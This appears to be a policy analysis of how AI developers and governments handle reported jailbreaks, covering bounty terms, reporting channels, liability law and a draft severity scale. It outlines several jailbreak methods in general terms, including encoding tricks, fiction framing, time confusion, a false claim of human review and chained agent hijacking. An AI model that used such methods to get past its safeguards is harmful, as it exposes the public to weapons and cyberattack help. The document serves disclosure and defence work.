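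OpenAI and Anthropic both report that they acted on what testers found. UK AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Some led to engineering changes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further classifier training. Testers working with Anthropic found that falsely claiming a human had reviewed the content could get it past an early classifier, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in an encoding, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

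The fastest repair in these accounts was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in it and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. The testers then combined the two with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Part of the attack relied on conventional software flaws, which engineers can often correct directly, so the episode is weak evidence of how quickly a company could fix a jailbreak that requires retraining a classifier.

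These are the companies' own accounts, and companies are unlikely to publicize findings they ignored. Barton-Cooper and Gleave of FAR.AI, one of the contracted testers, write that the companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set the timetable for updating safeguards themselves, and do not guarantee that they will act. A contractor could ask for the right to retest the fix or to publish after a certain date, but the developer can refuse and hire someone else. Secrecy terms may also prevent the contractor from reporting the finding to anyone else.

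### The agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

Britain publishes its agreements with developers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, signed one with OpenAI in July 2025 and another with Google DeepMind that December. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties agree to work together to mitigate security risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is a little firmer and promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. Both agreements are, by their own terms, voluntary and not legally binding, and neither mentions repairing a safeguard that UK AISI has broken.

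A voluntary arrangement also lets the company decide which models the institute sees. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. TNW summarized the report in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* but did not verify it. According to the FT, this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill for access to future models are in a poor position to insist that it fix a model already in use.

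In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda in August 2024 with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as non-binding. MeriTalk reported that the institute planned to give the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements". A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that both deals remain in force in updated form. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

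The official description of CAISI's testing agreements suggests that they impose no duty to repair. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they support "voluntary product improvements" and allow the government to assess models before and after release. The Commerce Department has apparently not published the agreements themselves, so one could still contain such a duty. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, often of models with reduced safeguards or none.

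The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its official remit is still voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations. As of November 2026, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This matters to developers because they hand over unprotected models and details of their defences on the understanding that CAISSI is a technical body. If the White House hears of every weakness CAISSI finds, developers may become more reluctant to share, because they expect findings to lead to political pressure.

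### The June executive order and the unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mainly with models before their release. It directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to qualify, with the help of a classified test of cyber abilities. The order contains no procedure for jailbreaks found after launch.

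The order also bars anyone from reading that section as authority for a mandatory licensing scheme. Ten days later, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to Fable 5. He relied on export control law, and the president had limited only what that section could authorise, so the requirement did not formally contradict the order. But a developer that had read the order as a promise of voluntary dealings would have been badly surprised.

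The order also sets up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in ordinary software, not for jailbreaks. The Treasury is to run it with companies that volunteer, coordinating the search for flaws, confirming them and helping to distribute patches. If a jailbroken model found a flaw in the software that hospitals use for patient records, the clearinghouse could help get that flaw patched, but the model's developer would still be responsible for repairing its safeguards.

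The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing AI models in early August. Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that administration officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House on 4 August. The officials did not plan to release the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. At first it did not apply to open-weight models. According to the Center for AI Safety, WIRED then reported that the White House planned to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

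Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* describes how the framework drew opposition from both safety advocates and sceptics of regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the text. Secrecy is a particular problem for disputes over fixes, because even if the framework contains a rule on jailbreaks found after release, a researcher who doesn't know of it can't invoke it, and the public can't tell whether officials are applying it equally to rival companies. The Center for AI Safety doubts that the framework will stay voluntary in practice, given that the government has already used other powers to restrict access to models.

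### Anthropic's pledges of 30 June

When the export controls ended, Anthropic published a list of commitments to the US government. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will work alongside the government's testers. It will also share its threat intelligence reports before publication, provide computing power for government research, and work with other companies towards a shared voluntary standard.

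Anthropic has committed to "quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts" when someone identifies a significant jailbreak. It has also committed to sharing the new safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them independently. Anthropic evidently expects to build new safeguards, but it doesn't promise to do so in every case or by any date. It decides which jailbreaks are significant enough to report.

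Even so, Anthropic may be under more pressure to keep these promises than any other developer. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if the company broke the commitments he listed in his letter, which overlap with the published ones. This threat to Anthropic's business would not apply to a competitor with the same weakness. Anthropic asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

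### Whether every flaw needs a fix

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to fix any reported jailbreak "as a matter of urgency". Officials reportedly went further during the June talks and asked for guardrails that no one could bypass. Requiring developers to fix everything has the advantage of simplicity. A company couldn't avoid a fix to save money by calling the finding minor, which matters when companies grade the findings themselves.

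There is also good evidence that flaws a developer might dismiss as harmless can become serious. CAISI considered the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities useless to attackers until it found something to combine them with. Anthropic reports that government testers built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Fixes have drawbacks, and the supply of jailbreaks is practically endless. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 is meant to stop a technique that the company believed gave attackers nothing new, but it also blocks more harmless coding work. If Anthropic did the same for every paraphrase and every trick that reached into its safety margin, the model would refuse much of programmers' ordinary work, and the company's engineers would have less time for the jailbreaks that could get someone killed.

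A duty to fix jailbreaks according to their risk is therefore more workable, and Anthropic has proposed to act on that basis. To be fair to finders and the public, it would need two additions. The developer should have to investigate every credible report, even if it looks trivial, and look again if someone improves the technique or combines it with others. Someone other than the developer should also be able to challenge the risk grade, because a company that controls both the grade and the timetable has in effect promised only to do what it thinks best.

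### How liability pulls both ways

Where the law doesn't directly require developers to fix a jailbreak, the prospect of a lawsuit may be their strongest legal incentive to do so. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A company that investigated a report and promptly fixed the weakness has a stronger defense than one that left it open.

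The same rule can make a company nervous about keeping records. Suppose a developer receives a jailbreak report in March, and an engineer writes in an internal message that it is serious and needs fixing by April. The company misses that deadline, and in May a criminal uses the jailbreak to attack a hospital. The patients' lawyers could use the message as strong evidence against the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that creating such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They suggest that this may be why some companies don't answer reports.

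Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that any company has ignored a report out of fear of liability, and understaffing could explain the silence just as well. Ignoring reports isn't a safe strategy, since courts can hold a company responsible for dangers it should have known about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do have evidence that developers worry about liability in general. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against it, and OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash.

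American courts are only beginning to work out how liability law applies to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the plaintiff could pursue product liability claims over defects in the app's design. The quality of ChatGPT's safeguards is directly at issue in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed that August after his suicide. They allege that their son got around ChatGPT's refusals by saying he was writing a story. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass protective measures. If courts accept that defence, developers would face less risk of liability to users who jailbreak a model and come to harm. The defence would be much weaker against a claim by someone who never used the model but was harmed in an attack that another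 person planned with it.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it results from a lack of software updates needed to keep the product safe. The manufacturer's liability isn't reduced if a third party, such as a hacker exploiting a vulnerability, contributed to the damage. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer itself, which could affect deployers that retrain a model. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

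Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for harms such as death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. After an attack on a hospital, an injured patient could have a claim, but the hospital could not recover its own losses under the directive. Courts will also have to decide whether a jailbreak is a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and developers will point out that they have always said no model is fully resistant.

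The directive gives developers some incentive to disclose their records of jailbreak reports. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A developer could therefore lose a case by withholding its reports, although one that never kept any would have nothing to hand over.

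## Reporting a jailbreak: channels, secrecy terms and disclosure

The best place for an outsider to report a serious jailbreak depends mostly on what it unlocks and whether it also works on other companies' models. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers offering any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

### Invited bounties

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons, and people have to apply to join.

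Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted applicants get free access to the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers, along with a set of harmful biological questions. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to a wide range of such questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new one, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It judges the answers against an internal rubric, at its own discretion.

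OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered its full reward for a single prompt that made the model answer all five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. If a prompt worked on only four, OpenAI could choose to give a smaller award. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the full reward to $50,000 and turned the temporary bounty into a permanent programme for its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward.

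Both companies make participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal a jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's non-disclosure terms for the GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Suppose a participant in Anthropic's programme submits a jailbreak and then discovers that it also works on ChatGPT. OpenAI needs to know, but the participant has agreed not to reveal jailbreaks outside the programme without Anthropic's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally ambiguous whether the participant may tell a second company. Anyone who suspects that a jailbreak works on several models therefore has good reason to check, and to alert the other companies, before signing such an agreement.

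Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why finders would accept such terms just to tell a company about its own faults, perhaps for no money. Users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants in OpenAI's bounty have no recourse if the company rejects their submission. Participants do get permission to attack the model, as well as the chance of a reward.

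### Open programmes, inboxes and feedback buttons

After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, for reporting cyber jailbreaks in that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

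They argue that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because it came under more outside pressure over them, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing fits, since the programme followed the export controls. But there is also a safety reason to be stricter about biology, because any weapon instructions a jailbreak produced are still dangerous after the developer has fixed it, even if the prompt no longer is. That justifies keeping the model's answers secret, but it is a weaker reason to hide the fact that someone found a jailbreak.

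People outside Anthropic's biological bounty have had a way to report universal jailbreaks involving biological threats, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have no safe way to disclose one directly. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form for these reports. It did not promise a reply or explain what the finder could publish.

Anthropic makes firmer promises to people who find ordinary software flaws. Under the terms of its security bounty from May 2026, it acknowledges reports within three business days, supports the finder's right to publish at an agreed time and says it will never try to stop them reporting similar flaws to other organisations. These terms exclude jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to report to a separate email address.

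OpenAI has a Safety Bug Bounty and a Security Bug Bounty alongside its biological one, as well as a form for reporting harmful content. Longpre and colleagues found that the form did not allow anonymous reports and had no route to public disclosure.

Elsewhere a finder may have only a general address. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes problems with its models from its bounty and directs them to a safety inbox. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. This is one person's experience with one message, but a company should catch this kind of report in its safety inbox.

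Google relies on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form to report unlawful content. Google does not acknowledge the thumbs-down, and it warns that filling in the form does not guarantee action. Neither tool has a place to explain the jailbreak technique, so Google would see the bad answer without learning how to reproduce it.

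Finders can also report a jailbreak to an outside body. CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's product and lets finders stay anonymous. CISA also takes reports about any system, but the form that Longpre and colleagues examined is for security incidents, and a jailbreak found in a test may not qualify. Amazon's chief executive could take his company's Fable 5 finding straight to the Treasury Secretary, but few independent researchers could do the same.

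| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Reply or follow-up | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | No deadline in the terms | Only their participation, unless Anthropic agrees to more |
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | No deadline in the announcement | A non-disclosure agreement applies |
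| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anthropic reviews reports, with no deadline in its announcement | The finding, at a time agreed with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's public form | Anyone | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | None promised | No terms given |
| SpaceXAI's safety inbox | Anyone | Problems with its models | Only an automatic reply in Barton-Cooper's test | No agreement to sign |
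| Google's in-product feedback | Users | Individual answers | None promised | No agreement to sign |
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Flaws in any company's product | CERT/CC contacts the companies, which may not answer | The finding, with timing coordinated through CERT/CC |
| CISA's incident form | People reporting a security incident | Any company's system | CISA may coordinate with other organisations | No route to publication |
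| Publishing directly | Anyone | Anything | None | Whatever the law and any agreements allow |

### How AI companies' policies treat jailbreaks

The gaps go well beyond the leading developers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a University of Edinburgh study, covers 264 companies drawn from lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner. The researchers looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on the main bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found that 96 companies (36%) had no public way to report a flaw. Another 40% ran a paid bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address.

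Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers sorted what these companies' policies accepted and rejected, and two researchers checked the method by independently coding the same 100 passages, with strong agreement. Companies accepted jailbreaks in three of the 11 mentions and excluded them in eight. They accepted flaws that gave unauthorized access to data in all nine mentions.

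The researchers name jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) as the flaws companies most commonly exclude. Companies accepted hallucinations in only one of seven mentions, a lower rate than for jailbreaks. They excluded harmful or insecure output more often, 12 times, but also accepted it 10 times. With so few mentions, a few policy changes could shift these proportions. The study also ended in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its cyber programme.

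A company that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty may still accept reports of them. Eight companies, including OpenAI at the time, kept AI problems out of their main programme but offered another channel without rewards. Google and Meta excluded jailbreaks but were among the nine companies the researchers considered most supportive of AI flaw reports in general. Someone who finds a jailbreak can easily mistake such a policy for an invitation to report it.

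### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google gave two main reasons in the policies the Edinburgh researchers studied. The first is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", whereas security bounties traditionally reward flaws that let an attacker harm someone else, for example by reading another customer's email. This is a sensible way to decide which flaws threaten users' accounts, but a misused model can also harm people who have never used it, for example if a jailbroken chatbot produces working malware.

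Google's second reason is that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI has similarly said that model safety problems are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. Because universal jailbreaks are so plentiful, a company that paid for every one could spend a lot of money and staff time without making the model much safer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some fixes block a whole class of jailbreaks at once. Even without a complete fix, a report can be useful, because a company that knows a technique can search its records for people using it and close their accounts. Google's argument therefore supports limiting which reports earn money, but it doesn't justify making someone with a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons report it through a thumbs-down button.

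### When CERT/CC treated jailbreaks as vulnerabilities

CERT/CC has handled some jailbreaks much as it handles software flaws. In the first of two cases from 2025, a jailbreak nicknamed Time Bandit exploited ChatGPT's confusion about the historical period of a conversation. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), 45 days later.

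CERT/CC's staff had reproduced the jailbreak themselves. ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its usage policies, then answered it anyway. This was useful evidence for OpenAI because one part of the system had evidently flagged the request as forbidden without stopping the answer. CERT/CC reported that OpenAI had mitigated the problem by the time of publication, and quoted a spokesperson thanking the centre for disclosing it.

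The second case was harder because it involved several companies. In April 2025, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two techniques that worked on different models with almost identical wording. One, called Inception, affected products from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The other affected seven of the eight. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought they were more dangerous because they worked on so many systems.

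CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral 50 days before publication. Meta had 38 days' notice, and X, which offered the Grok chatbot, had 17.

DeepSeek was the only company with a statement in CERT/CC's vendor records. It said the "internal parameters" and system prompt in the reported example were hallucinations, so the model had not leaked real information. It considered the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability, and said it would keep improving the model's protection.

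DeepSeek disputed the category but did not deny that someone could get past its safeguards. CERT/CC's record nevertheless listed DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, while the main text of the same note named it among the affected companies. A customer who checked only the status would have concluded there was nothing to worry about. These labels work better for software, where a product either contains the faulty code or does not.

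The note is also unclear about what the other companies did. CERT/CC wrote that various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Yet it lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as having unknown status and having provided no statement. Some companies may have replied privately, but an outsider can't tell from the note which ones had made a fix.

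A later complaint suggests why that matters. In December 2026, *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reported a researcher's claim that Anthropic had marked two of his jailbreaks as resolved. He said he had tried one of them, also called Inception, a few days before Anthropic's stock market launch in November, and exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. He also said the company had not answered his reports. This is weak evidence about Anthropic because it is one researcher's account, taken from a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. An independent retest could settle whether he is right.

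CERT/CC's involvement produced a public record of when each company learned of the problem. In its notes, CERT/CC outlined the techniques but left out the full prompts, which made the jailbreaks a little harder to copy. It could not make the companies answer, and the notes include no test results after a fix.

### Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

A finder who jailbreaks a shop's chatbot may not know which company developed the model behind it, and one who does may still have to write to several companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to send a separate report to each organisation whose AI service is affected. This is slow because the forms differ. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with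 other organisations.

The researchers built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, to reduce this work. They consulted 49 people at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool directs reports involving such material to specialised authorities, because even sending the evidence could be a crime. For other reports, the first answers determine the later questions. Only six fields are required, but a finder can give much more detail.

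FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. When the finder identifies a model, the tool suggests its developer and relevant coordinators and databases as recipients. The finder chooses among them, and the tool sends the report through their official email addresses or software connections. The finder can also download the report and send it privately. The tool doesn't keep a copy by default. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, can send reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process.

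FLARE-AI makes it easier to send a report, but each recipient still decides what to do with it. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers and improved confusing questions, but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Each additional organisation that receives an unfixed jailbreak is also another place it could leak from, so a finder may want to begin with the affected developers and one coordinator.

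Developers can also share jailbreaks with each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its member firms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the firms to use it heavily and publish how much they use it. Outsiders currently have little information to judge it by. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' systems too.

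Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks all year, check who was submitting them and assess every report by the same standard. It would then tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers could use its secure systems to share examples for training classifiers. Once the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay a reward funded by the developers, and release figures on how long each model took to fix.

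For a jailbreak like Inception, this would mean one report and one publication date. Every developer would get the same amount of warning, instead of some getting 50 days and another 17. The published repair times would show which companies were slow. CERT/CC already does part of this work, but it doesn't pay finders or run a shared store of training examples.

Anyone who broke into the clearinghouse could steal a collection of working jailbreaks, a danger that Longpre and colleagues also raise about centralising information on flaws. Developers would pay for the rewards and might press for lenient treatment. The clearinghouse would also have to decide what to do when one company had fixed a flaw and another had not. If it waited for the slowest company, that company could delay publication for everyone.

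The software clearinghouse in President Trump's June executive order would not fill this role.

### Legal protection for finders

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow its rules. Anthropic offers one in its security bounty, but it decides whether someone acted in good faith. It also requires people to report without threats or demands for payment. Because the bounty excludes jailbreaks, someone who emails one to the address in the same policy can't be sure the promise covers them.

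*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found a safe harbour in 67% of policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others. Even a policy that mentions AI flaws and includes a safe harbour can exclude jailbreaks, so the higher figure does not show that jailbreak researchers are protected.

A company can promise not to sue a researcher or close their account, but it can't stop a prosecutor from acting or give permission to attack another company's model. Someone who tests one jailbreak on five companies' models needs permission from all five. Government testers can negotiate an exemption from account bans, but an independent researcher could lose an account while gathering the evidence the company needs to reproduce the jailbreak.

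### Secrecy or publication

The strongest reason to keep an unfixed jailbreak secret is that malicious users could copy a working prompt if it were posted on social media. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial tool that uses jailbroken Claude models to attack computer systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models to get help with weapons and attack planning.

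Publishing an unfixed jailbreak also helps defenders less than publishing an unfixed software flaw. A company that learns of a flaw in its email server can switch the server off until a patch arrives, but people who might be harmed by someone using a jailbroken model can't cut off that person's access. Companies that offer the model in their own products could add a filter, but a coordinator can warn them privately.

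Keeping a jailbreak secret is dangerous if the developer doesn't use the time to fix it. Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI shows that a report can go unanswered, and the finder may then see publication as the only way to get attention. Anthropic has warned that some people might sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them. Longpre and colleagues partly blame hard-to-find reporting channels for the many jailbreaks that people post on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

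A finder's silence can also affect how urgently a company treats the report. In Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for how easily attackers could obtain it. That is a reasonable measure of immediate risk, but someone else may find the same technique the next day. A careful finder should not get a slower response than one who threatens to publish. Companies also need to know whether a finder plans to publish, but of the forms Longpre and colleagues compared, only CERT/CC's and Google's asked.

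Permanent secrecy is much harder to defend than secrecy until a fix. Even after a fix, the technique may still help attackers who adapt it or try it on another model, which can be a good reason to withhold the full prompt. But that doesn't require hiding that someone broke the safeguards or how long the developer took to respond. Without that information, the public has to rely on the company's own account of how safe its model is.

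Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a non-disclosure agreement that would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but would let the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or once an agreed period had passed. The finder could also tell governments and other affected developers. Software researchers commonly give developers 90 days before publishing. Jailbreak reports also need a fixed limit, because otherwise a developer could keep the finder silent by leaving the jailbreak unfixed.

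## Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A severity grade helps a developer with dozens of open jailbreak reports decide which one its engineers should work on first and which can wait. The developer can't expect to clear the list. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article by a security practitioner.

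Governments also need a way to grade jailbreaks. If people can jailbreak every model, the existence of a jailbreak is not enough reason to restrict one, so officials have to show that a particular jailbreak is unusually dangerous. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS while Fable 5 was still offline, recommends that the government match its response to the jailbreak's severity, from a patch for the mildest to loss of public access for the most severe. Anthropic and the administration had no shared scale in June, so one side could call Amazon's finding narrow and the other could call it serious without either defining its term.

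### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with its Glasswing partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave name Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the collaborators. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

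A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does one success take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 0 if it adds nothing to what widely available tools can do | 4 if the output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work on? | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
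| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

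Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in prompting. A jailbreak that takes an AI specialist a week to reproduce but yields work that impresses a veteran hacker would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

Capability gain also depends on how reliable the output is. If a model produces 20 supposed exploits and only two work, the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones, so Anthropic lowers the score. This makes sense when checking the exploits is difficult, but it understates the jailbreak's seriousness when an attacker can run all 20 and see which succeed.

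The grader scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the scoring ends and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however public or easy to use it is. Otherwise the grader adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level.

Graders can then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives some reasons for raising it and allows others. The jailbreak may have produced something that requires a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit a fundamental capability of the model, so a mitigation is unlikely soon. Or it may become much more dangerous when combined with other open findings.

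That last reason fits awkwardly with the rule about zero capability gain. A grader who scores a jailbreak at zero could file it as informational and forget it, yet the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities became dangerous only in combination. The draft would be safer if it required graders to reopen such a finding whenever someone discovers a flaw that an attacker could combine with it.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

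Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a logging tool that a huge number of Java programs use. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a short piece of text.

If someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain is high, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw at that point. The grader then goes on to the other axes. If the technique finds only this flaw, it scores 0 for breadth. The grader could still raise the final level, because the output is a new critical flaw in software used almost everywhere.

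If someone uses the same jailbreak today, the model gives the same output, but every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic makes a similar comparison when it decides what Fable 5 should block in the first place. It sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, which Fable 5 should always block.
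- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, which it blocks until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to legitimate users.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning public systems, much of which it allows, although the safety margin catches a large share.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging and installing patches, which it should allow.

Searching for vulnerabilities is high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find them, and low-risk if they can. The same request can therefore move to a lower risk category when a competitor releases a better model.

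Severity does not always follow these categories. Ransomware is prohibited regardless of who else can write it. But a jailbreak that produces only ransomware no better than what criminals already have has zero capability gain, so the scoring ends at CJS-0.

### Scoring two invented reports

Suppose a researcher jailbreaks a model and gets it to find a flaw that other public models miss in one company's hospital scheduling software. The jailbreak takes expert prompting and dozens of attempts, and it fails on every other program the researcher tries. The researcher tells only the model's developer.

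Someone else posts a prompt on social media that gets the model to write working attack code for many kinds of software, usually on the first try. The prompt saves professional hackers weeks of work, and the attacks could do severe damage.

| Step | Hospital software flaw (narrow) | Posted prompt (universal) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2, because it beats other tools but falls short of expert work | 4, because it greatly speeds up experts and the consequences are severe |
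| Breadth | 0, because it works on one vulnerability | Top score, because it works on many kinds of target |
| Ease of weaponization | 1, because it needs skilled prompting and many retries | Top score, because it usually works first time |
| Discoverability | 0, because a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Top score, because it is public |
| Sum | 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 3 | The highest possible total |
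| Provisional level | Towards the bottom of the scale | CJS-4, critical |
| Judgment | Could go up if most hospitals use the software | Already at the top |

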